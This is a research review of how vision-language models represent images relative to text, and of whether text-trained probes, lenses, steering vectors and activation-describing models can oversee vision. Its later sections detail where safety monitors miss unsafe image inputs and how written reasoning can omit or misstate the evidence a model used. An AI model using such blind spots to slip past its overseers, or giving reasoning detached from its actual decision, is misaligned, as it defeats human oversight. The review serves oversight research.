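A vision encoder receives a picture of the printed word "horse" as pixels, just as it receives a photograph of a horse. It could recognise the letters without connecting them to the animal. But CLIP's vision encoder has multimodal neurons that respond to both a person's face and their written name, which suggests that it connects written words to what they refer to, at least in some cases.

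In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) compared how CLIP and two encoders trained only on images, DINO and MAE, represent photographs and printed words. Each model has about a billion parameters. At each layer, the researchers trained a classifier to sort photographs into 143 classes and tested it on pictures of the printed class names. They then trained a classifier on the printed names and tested it on the photographs.

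In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the layers, and recognition of printed words from about 60%. Transfer between photographs and words began to rise noticeably only after the 90% point. DINO and MAE learned to recognise both, but transfer stayed near chance in every layer.

To find out whether CLIP matched meaning or only spelling, Karki and colleagues used 90 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". For a photograph of a horse, they computed

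Δ = cos(photograph, printed "horse") − cos(photograph, printed "house")

In early and middle layers, the photograph was about equally similar to both words. In CLIP's last layers, its similarity to "house" fell more than its similarity to "horse", so Δ became positive. This did not happen in the DINO and MAE models of the same size.

The result only partly contradicts earlier work. As Karki and colleagues summarise it, Wang and Ma (2025) also found differences in meaning only in the final layers, but argued that these differences mostly reflect better discrimination of spelling. Lemesle and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP does not share its representations of written words with those of images. Karki and colleagues agree that spelling dominates in the early layers, but dispute that it still does in the final layers.

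The horse/house test rules out a match based on similar spelling, but not one based on words and things that occur together. According to research that Karki and colleagues cite, about half of CLIP's training images contain text, and most of those images have captions that repeat it. Pictures of horses would then often include the printed word "horse" and seldom "house". CLIP could learn from this to connect the word with the right thing, which is enough for grounding in the narrow sense, but the association might not extend to phrases. When the researchers matched images with printed descriptions, CLIP scored low on all types, doing best on number ("3 apples"), less well on size ("tiny orange") and worst on direction ("apple right of banana").

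Captions do not seem to be necessary for the association. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images without captions, also showed clear transfer in its deep layers. It differed from the smaller models in both size and amount of data, so either could explain the transfer. Increasing size alone, from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, had little effect on transfer.

These experiments concern the second sense of "shared", but within a single encoder. Both inputs are pictures, so a match does not show that a printed word resembles the same word typed into the prompt. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares printed and typed text in complete VLMs by giving them questions either as text or as an image of the text. The image version lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 11.7 for GPT-5.2. Among open models, the loss was 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and 31.0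 for NEO-9B-SFT.

Difficulty in recognising letters does not fully explain such losses. Ovis2.5-9B lost only 1.0 point on questions about perception but 15.7 on those that required multimodal knowledge. It may have read the printed words but used them less effectively than typed ones. A small loss is also ambiguous, because a model could process printed and typed words with the same features or convert the print into text first. The scores are therefore relevant to the fourth sense of "shared" but cannot establish whether it holds. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) cites internal evidence of a common route, in which the attention heads needed to read printed text also read the meaning of regions without text, such as "feathers" at a bird's wing.

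### Objects that are not there

POPE is a widely used test of object hallucination. Each item pairs an image with a yes/no question, such as "Is there a clock in the image?", and the model hallucinates if it says yes when the object is absent. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), randomly deleting 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only about 3%. The paper therefore questions whether POPE scores reflect reliance on visual evidence.

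But redundancy could explain much of this result. Neo and colleagues found that an object and its adjacent patches covered 33 tokens on average in LLaVA 1.5. If each token has a 75% chance of deletion, the probability that all 33 disappear is 0.75³³, or less than 1 in 10,000. About eight would usually remain. Even the object's own 13 tokens would all disappear only about 2% of the time. Deleting every visual token would better test whether the model needs the image.

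POPE does not directly test any of the four senses of "shared", because it has no text version of each image to compare it with. It also cannot show why a model gave a wrong answer. The vision encoder may have lost the information, the language model may have received it but not used it, or a prior expectation may have overridden it. Distinguishing these causes requires a probe and a second question about something for which the model has no prior expectation either way.

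| Cause | Probe on the encoder's vectors | Answer when nothing creates an expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the information | Fails | Near chance |
| The language model ignores it | Succeeds | Near chance |
| Expectation overrides it | Succeeds | Usually right |

Without the probe, the first two causes look the same. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by comparing answers with probes on the encoder, the projection and the language model's output. Real errors can also have several causes at once, as with the model that reported five fingers on a six-fingered hand.

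### What the encoder contains and what the model answers

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured the first two causes directly. They used four existing models, each joining a different vision encoder to the language model Vicuna. The models' developers had trained only the projection, leaving the encoders unchanged. For each task, the team compared the full model's answers with a readout, a simple calculation on the encoder's vectors. For example, to match a marked point in one image with one of four points in another, the readout chose the point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity. The team also gave the full model a blank image. The results for DINOv2 were as follows:

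| Task | Options | Readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 4 | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Match the same point in two views | 4 | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Choose the nearer object | 2 | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Match parts with the same function | 4 | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Match the style of a painting | 2 | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
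| Find the different object | 3 or 4 | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

The full model did much worse than the readout on every task, and often no better than it did with a blank image. The other three encoders showed the same pattern. Readouts from the projection and from the language model's layers generally worked about as well as those from the encoder, so the information was not lost along the way. Adding as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. When the researchers trained the encoder, the projection or the language model on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of parameters in each case, training the language model usually helped most. They conclude that the language model's use of visual information is the main limitation.

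However, the readout has an advantage because it receives the locations of the points and a rule for comparing them, while the full model has to find the labelled dots, interpret the question and answer with a letter. After training, the language model attended more to the dots and labels, so it may have failed originally partly because it had trouble following the exercise, although answering a user's question requires these steps too.

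Fu and colleagues also attribute the errors to language priors, because the models chose the letters A to D in similar proportions with and without the image. The proportions could be similar even if the image changed many individual answers. A preference for one letter is not an expectation about the scene, so this finding supports the second cause more than the third. It bears on the fourth sense of "shared" only indirectly, in that visual information cannot play the same causal role as text if it hardly affects the answer.

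Newer models have closed much of this gap for things that have names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching test with Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. They divided points on objects into those with a familiar name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. They also used common and randomly generated shapes, and the faces of celebrities and invented people. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the readout from the best layer.

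| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented people | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

For named parts, the better of the two answers came within 3.3 points of the readout, compared with 13.7 for unnamed parts. With random shapes, written reasoning made the answers worse, apparently because the model invented descriptions that misled it. But the difference was small for faces, and the smallest InternVL3.5 model had a larger gap for named parts than for unnamed ones.

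Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs turn what they can name into words and compare the words instead of the images. In support of this, the logit lens returned more distinct words for familiar shapes than for random ones. The models also did best where visual tokens resembled particular words, which connects the test to the second sense of "shared". Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes improved its matching, which suggests that the names themselves help. Training on the matching task itself worked even better, even though the shapes were then harder to tell apart with the lens. The models therefore learned to use names as a shortcut, but matching does not depend on them.

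*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that when a model counts objects in an image, probes can predict both the true number and the number the model will give, but the two sets of probes rely on different directions in the model's activations. Strengthening the direction for the true count improved the answers, which is evidence that the information was available but not fully used. The researchers tried this intervention in only one model, and the images were synthetic, with at most nine objects.

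Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that deeper layers often attended to the relevant region of an image even when the model answered wrongly. Highlighting that region improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that a model must recognise the entity in a picture before it can recall facts about it. A model that has both the visual information and the relevant fact could therefore still fail, because it recognises the entity too late and has too few layers left for recall.

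### When expectation replaces the image

Researchers can test whether a model answers from expectation by changing an image so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In a familiar illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal. If someone lengthens one of them, a model that relies on the image should change its answer, while a model that has memorised the illusion may still call them equal. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models kept the same answer after such changes.

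Memory is a plausible explanation, but the paper also lists low resolution and poorly separated visual representations as possible causes. A model whose encoder missed the longer line would also give the memorised answer. Removing the image rules out this kind of encoder error, and *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work in which models described images that were absent. These descriptions show that expectation alone can supply visual details, but not that it overrides visual evidence.

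VLMs can miss hidden content even when the input contains enough information to recognise it. *SemVink* (2025) reports that VLMs missed text or objects hidden in detailed images but recognised them after the researchers reduced the resolution. In one example, the models succeeded when the redundant region took up 6 or 10 consecutive visual tokens and failed when it took up 666. The paper attributes the failures to attention to background detail, which masks the overall shape. The detailed image contains everything in the smaller one, so the pixels were sufficient, but the result doesn't show whether the encoder failed to represent the shape or the language model failed to use it.

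## Tests of internal readings as a means of oversight

When a model misses something in a picture, a researcher can leave the cause open and plan another experiment. A person who has to decide whether to act on the model's answer cannot wait for that. They need a reading, from a lens, a probe or a feature, that they can rely on for this image and this answer. Such a reading has to meet several requirements:

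- It covers the concepts that matter. A detector for 80 kinds of object gives no warning about an 81st.
- It matches what the model uses. A label can describe a vector well even if the vector has no effect on the answer.
- It holds on unfamiliar inputs, since the cases that most need checking are often unlike the examples behind the detector.
- Its users know its error rates, separately for missed cases and false alarms.
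- It is affordable for the number of inputs it has to check. Attribution graphs, which took about 20 GPU-hours per answer to interpret in Gemma 3, are affordable only for a few.

### False alarms when bad cases are rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million inputs contain 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes 10,094 alarms, or about 106 for each true catch. If π is the share of bad inputs, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

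alarms per true catch = 1 + (1 − π) f / (π r)

Catching every bad input would reduce the figure only from 106 to 101, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 12. When bad inputs are rare, a monitor's usefulness therefore depends mostly on its false-alarm rate, which an overall accuracy score can hide.

A monitor with these error rates can still work as a first filter, because it leaves only 1% of the inputs for a slower check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 2 alarms would remain per true catch. But two probes on the same vectors are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence.

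False-alarm rates can also change greatly from one set of inputs to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on text models. A probe trained on a base model had a similar AUC on two models derived from it, even though further training had rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. If one harmless prompt in 100 sounded harmful, they alone would add between 31 and 44 false alarms per true catch in the example above.

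The two results are compatible because AUC only measures whether bad inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would start to flag harmless inputs. Switching from text to images is a larger change than switching between two sets of prompts, so a high AUC on text is weak evidence that a detector's threshold will work on images.

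### Detecting and erasing hallucinated objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned the logit lens into a detector. For an object o, they applied the lens to every visual token at every layer of the language model and kept the highest probability that it gave to the object's name:

c_o = max over layers l and visual tokens i of P_l,i(o)

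They call c_o the model's internal confidence that the object is present. To test it, they had LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with about 7 billion parameters, describe 5,000 photographs from COCO, then checked whether c_o separated the objects actually present from those the models had hallucinated. The baseline was the probability the model gave to the object's name when it wrote the description.

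Internal confidence did much better, raising average precision by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP, and AUC by 45% and 50%. These appear to be relative gains, like those in the paper's other comparisons. If so, the baseline's AUC was at most 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.67 for InstructBLIP, since an AUC cannot exceed 1. Part of the improvement therefore reflects a weak baseline. The result still shows that the visual tokens contained evidence against some objects that the models went on to describe.

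The same values indicate where in an image the model locates an object. Jiang and colleagues used them to outline objects in ImageNet photographs and labeled 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for LLaVA's attention maps and 75.6% for a method that uses only the CLIP encoder.

They also tried to erase hallucinated objects. They took the language model's vector t for the object's name and changed every visual token k that pointed partly in its direction:

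k' = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t, if k · t > 0

With α = 1, this removes the component along t. The researchers used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses the component. With α = 3.5, for example, a component of 2 becomes −5, which pushes the visual token away from the word. The table shows how the descriptions changed when the researchers used human annotations to choose which objects to erase.

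| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects that disappeared, erased one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real objects that disappeared, erased one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Hallucinated objects that disappeared, erased together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Hallucinated share of all objects mentioned, before erasure | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| The same share after erasing the hallucinated objects together | 8.9% | 11.2% |

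The difference between the first two rows helps when correcting descriptions, because erasing a real object by mistake usually does no harm. It is a problem for oversight, because someone who erased "clock" to test whether LLaVA had used the clock in a photograph would usually find that LLaVA still mentioned it. Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the visual tokens than real ones. Another possible reason is that a real object's image direction differs from the word's direction, as in the 55-degree example from Lee and colleagues, so erasing the word's direction leaves most of the visual signal in place.

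The last two rows show that, as a side effect, the new descriptions must have contained other hallucinated objects. If 72.8% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects had disappeared without being replaced, the hallucinated share would have fallen from 14.6% to about 4.4%, but it fell only to 11.2%.

In practice, nobody has annotations marking which objects to erase. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined the two steps, erasing any object whose internal confidence was below 0.2 in InstructBLIP or 0.1 in LLaVA. They counted the hallucinated objects in descriptions of 500 other COCO photographs.

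| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps several candidate texts while writing) | 564 | 583 |
| Greedy decoding (always takes the likeliest next token) | 512 | 532 |
| OPERA (penalises attention patterns typical of hallucination) | 472 | 462 |
| Detection and erasure, with beam search | 419 | 444 |

The paper reports reductions of 26% and 24% relative to beam search, which leaves about three quarters of the hallucinated objects. Beam search is a fair baseline because the method uses it too, but the improvement over OPERA is only 11% and 4%. The researchers also chose the layers and the edit strength on COCO photographs and tested them on more COCO photographs, so the results are limited evidence about screenshots or medical scans.

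Damianos and colleagues tested whether the shape of attribution graphs could warn of hallucinations, and got a weaker result. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.68. Its balanced accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a random classifier. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated answers that the classifier catches and the share of correct answers that it passes. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, a classifier that caught 60% of hallucinations would also flag 40% of correct answers. Their test questions were probably harder, but their method also takes far more computation than a lens.

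### Probes for harmful content, from text to images

Developers have a lot of labelled text for training probes to recognise harmful requests. If images and text shared the relevant directions, probes trained on this text would also work when part of the request is in a picture. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected safe and unsafe requests paired with related images, and made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last position of the prompt.

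| Training data | Test data | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | about 90% |
| Text only | Image and text | about 60% |
| Image and text | Image and text | about 65% |

The probes trained on text classified about 95% of safe image inputs as safe, but they also classified about 70% of unsafe ones as safe. Used as a monitor, such a probe would catch about 30% of unsafe inputs and raise false alarms on about 5% of safe ones. If one input in 10,000 were unsafe, it would raise about 1,670 false alarms for each unsafe input it caught.

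Zou and colleagues attribute the misses to the added image, which shifts the vectors towards the side that the text probe treats as safe. The models complied with harmful requests more often when the shift pointed more strongly in that direction. They propose removing only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, which keeps most of the visual information. They report that the models then responded more safely without doing worse on visual reasoning.

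The last row of the table suggests that the shift is only part of the problem. A probe trained on image inputs can learn its own direction and threshold, but it did only slightly better. In these two models, the last position apparently contains little information that a linear probe can use to recognise unsafe image inputs. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025), which trained a small nonlinear network as a probe for each attention head, also found that safety probes differed in accuracy between text-only and multimodal inputs.

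The information may be easier to read at other positions. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, averaged the vectors of all tokens in a prompt and trained a small network on the result. To choose a layer, they compared matching and mismatched images and captions:

U = average cosine similarity of matching pairs − average cosine similarity of mismatched pairs

Subtracting the second average prevents a layer from scoring well just because all its vectors are similar. In Molmo-7B, an open VLM, the score was highest in layer 22 of 28. A classifier on that layer detected harmful image inputs with 88.3% accuracy. It was also about 120 times faster than the next fastest method, because it used vectors the model computes anyway.

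This means the method needs few resources, but it does not show that a text detector transfers to images, because Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on inputs with images. The 3,024 harmful training examples came from two datasets and the 517 harmless ones from a third, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. The image test sets that the paper describes are collections of harmful inputs, so a classifier that flagged everything would be 100% accurate on them. The 88.3% figure may therefore be weak evidence of how often the classifier flags harmless inputs.

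Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, offer a reason why text detectors miss harmful images. They studied ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters and paired every image with the same neutral request, so only the image could signal harm. It took about five directions to capture the difference between harmful and safe text, but at least 50 for images. Harmful photographs may vary more in appearance than harmful requests do in wording. Whatever the cause, a monitor that uses only the text directions would probably miss many kinds of visual harm. The models' refusals had a similar weakness because they depended mainly on the written request.

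*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a harmless image and a harmless caption become harmful only together, and reports that detectors trained on labelled examples transfer poorly to other kinds of harm. In a model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, a lens on the visual tokens cannot detect such a combination if the caption follows the image, because those tokens carry no information about the caption. A monitor would have to read later positions, where the model can combine the two.

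Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem for detectors in the most capable systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that probes are a useful addition to ordinary classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, but that both remain vulnerable to changes in the kind of input. The paper covers only input monitoring, so it does not address whether a probe could stop a response that goes wrong halfway through.

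### Steering with directions taken from text

Steering means adding a direction to a model's vectors to change its behaviour. If a direction learned from text changes a model's description of an image, the model uses that direction when it processes images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a feature for "red" to its visual tokens at layer 20. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only language model that PaliGemma2 was built from. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most likely answer for the colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

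They then tried to improve answers to questions about spatial relations and counting. One method, which they call mean shift, starts with sentences that contain words for the concept, such as words for positions. The steering vector is

m = average vector of the concept words − average vector of the other words in the same sentences

The researchers added this vector to the text tokens, the visual tokens or both. For spatial relations, the accuracy in per cent was as follows.

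| Model | No steering | Best prompt | Text tokens | Visual tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain came from steering the text tokens. In Idefics3, steering text tokens cannot affect the visual tokens that come before them, so the improvement there is better evidence that steering helps the model process the question than that text directions fit visual tokens. Steering the visual tokens alone changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, or from one fewer correct answer to five more on the 150 test questions. The colour example is better evidence of a shared direction, because it changed only the visual tokens and the researchers could predict the result.

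On five other datasets, mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, while the best prompt raised it by 1.0. Much of the gain from mean shift came from CLEVR, a dataset of synthetic scenes, on which Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain from mean shift would be about 4.6 points, still much larger than the gain from prompting.

The steering vectors in these experiments came from text, but Gan and colleagues used 500 to 600 questions about images to choose the layer and strength from 96 combinations per model. The main comparison also has no control that steers with a random vector of the same length. A vector for object attributes improved answers about spatial relations too, so part of the effect may not depend on the concept the vector is supposed to represent.

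A direction that works for steering can still fail at detection. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took directions from harmful texts that a model refused and added them to risky image-text inputs that it had failed to refuse. Many of the directions made refusal substantially more likely, and those from some layers affected risky inputs more than harmless ones. The later layers could respond to a text-derived safety direction while processing an image, but without steering, the image had not activated that direction strongly enough for the model to refuse. A probe along the same direction would therefore presumably have missed many of these inputs.

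Gan and colleagues searched for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features related to four visual concepts, including counting and spatial relations. They kept a feature if the language model o3-mini classified its explanation and the words that activated it most as fitting the concept. In dictionaries of 16,000 to 32,000 features, they found fewer than ten per concept, few enough for a person to inspect them all. However, they selected features using only text, which can be misleading, as with the "umpire" feature that responded to pugs in images. A feature used as a detector therefore still needs calibration and testing on images. An ordinary probe trained on the same images would be a sensible baseline, because the feature's readable label is of little use if the probe makes far fewer mistakes.

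### Models that describe activations in words

A lens returns a few words or sentences for a vector. Some newer methods train a language model to describe the vector, which could give an overseer a fuller account. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about another model's internal vectors. The answering model's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each vector and a question in ordinary language. The researchers adjust the length of the vectors, then insert them at the placeholders. The training tasks include predicting the text before or after the point where a vector was recorded, and answering questions about a hidden system prompt.

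Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* use two language models. The first turns a vector into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The accuracy of the reconstruction provides a check that an ordinary lens lacks, since a description that omits most of the vector's content should lead to a poor reconstruction. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions were informative for three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but they also contained false claims about the input, at a rate that did not fall with training.

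False claims of this kind are difficult to spot because the descriptions are fluent. Readers can tell that a lens has failed when it produces a list of unrelated words, but a full sentence about a clock tower gives them no such sign. Oracles may also leave concepts out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept that is present in a vector and one that the oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle does not mention a concept, an overseer therefore cannot conclude that the model did not represent it.

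These accounts concern text and do not establish that either method can describe a visual token. The training tasks described for activation oracles are textual, and Anthropic collected its training vectors by running large amounts of text through the target model. The methods might be able to describe visual tokens, since these often resemble words in context and activation oracles already adjust for visual tokens' longer vectors. But visual tokens in early layers tend to resemble text from deeper layers, so an oracle given the early layer's number might interpret the vector as the wrong kind of text.

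Researchers could use the reconstruction score to test a description of a single visual token, such as the one for a clock face. They would rebuild the token's vector from its description and compare the result with a reconstruction from another patch's description. If the right description led to a much better reconstruction, it would contain something specific to that patch. The remaining error would give a rough upper limit on how much of the vector the words failed to convey, because some of the error would come from the second model's mistakes. Researchers could then replace the original vector with the rebuilt one to see whether the missing part affects the answer.

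### What written reasoning reveals about an image

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest account of their behaviour for an overseer to get. But a sentence such as "the hands of the clock show half past three" does not always report what the model has just found in the image, even when it appears to. Models can describe images they never received, or invent descriptions that mislead them, as Qwen3-VL-8B apparently did with random shapes.

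*Mirage Probes* (2026) uses probes to study answers that only appear to show visual understanding. The probes use vectors from three open VLMs, averaged over the words of the response, the visual tokens, or both. The main results exclude MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images, because it yielded too few genuine answers for stable probing. Good wording is therefore weak evidence that an answer about a specialised image is based on that image.

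Ablation can test written reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning includes the claim that it read the time from the clock face. Researchers could remove the visual tokens on and around the clock, and in a separate run remove the same number of tokens elsewhere. If the answer survives the first removal, the model did not need the evidence cited in its reasoning. If the answer changes after researchers remove a sign with the opening hours, which the reasoning never mentioned, then the reasoning left out evidence the model used. An overseer needs both results, because an explanation can be accurate about each region it names and still omit the decisive one.

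An attention map cannot replace this test, since models can attend to the relevant region and still answer wrongly. Rewarding a model for naming evidence may be useful, but it cannot replace the test either. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* describes training that rewards a model for identifying the evidence in the image and in the text and for connecting the two. Compared with training on labels alone, it improved scores on 81% of the tests on unfamiliar kinds of harm, by an average of 2.5 points on macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class. But the reward applies to the text the model writes, so a model could learn to name the right evidence without making its decision depend on it.

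If a model carried out intermediate steps in image-like vectors instead of words, an overseer would lose even the partial record that written steps provide. The overseer could still remove parts of the image to see which regions affected the answer. To find out what the model did with those regions, the overseer would need to apply a lens to the intermediate vectors, but a loss that rewards only the final answer does not train those vectors to resemble words.

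### Text-based tools for overseeing vision

The best argument for overseeing vision with text-based tools is that a VLM has to convert what it sees into a form its language model can use. By the time it answers, it can process an image and an equivalent text with interchangeable components. A monitor at these late positions might therefore work for both, even if the earlier visual tokens look quite different from text. Visual tokens are also often readable as words from the first layers on. Text directions can also change a model's output. Applying them changed a reported colour, removed most of the hallucinated objects that researchers targeted, and made refusals of risky images more likely. Developers could reuse the probes, dictionaries and labelled examples they already have for text, with a much smaller set of images for calibration.

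This argument works best for things that have names and affect the answer through those names. For other visual content, a text-based tool may have the same weakness as the model it is meant to check. VLMs are worse at matching unnamed parts of objects than their own visual vectors would allow, probably because they rely on words where they can. A lens limited to words would have no good label for such a part, yet it would still return its five closest matches. This could be critical in a medical scan, where the important detail may be a slight change in texture that a correct label such as "lung" would not reveal.

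The evidence also gives little reason to be reassured when a text-based monitor flags nothing. Text probes classified most unsafe image inputs as safe, sparse dictionaries can lack a feature for the relevant concept, and oracle descriptions can omit what a vector contains. When a monitor does report a concept, that concept may fit the picture, which was enough for the LatentLens judge, and still have no influence on the model's answer. An overseer can check a reported concept against the image and then intervene on it, but has nothing to check when a concept goes unreported. A text-based monitor is therefore better suited to raising suspicions than to clearing a model's answer.

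Even the evidence for using internal readings to raise suspicions comes mostly from small models. Jiang, Zou, Verma, Gan and their colleagues all ran their image experiments on open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, and the largest model that Li and colleagues studied had 32 billion. Larger models may represent more visual content in ways that words can describe, or they may represent more detail of every kind, including detail that has no name. Measuring missed cases and false alarms on the images that a deployed system receives would help to settle this, but outside researchers usually cannot access those images or the internal vectors.
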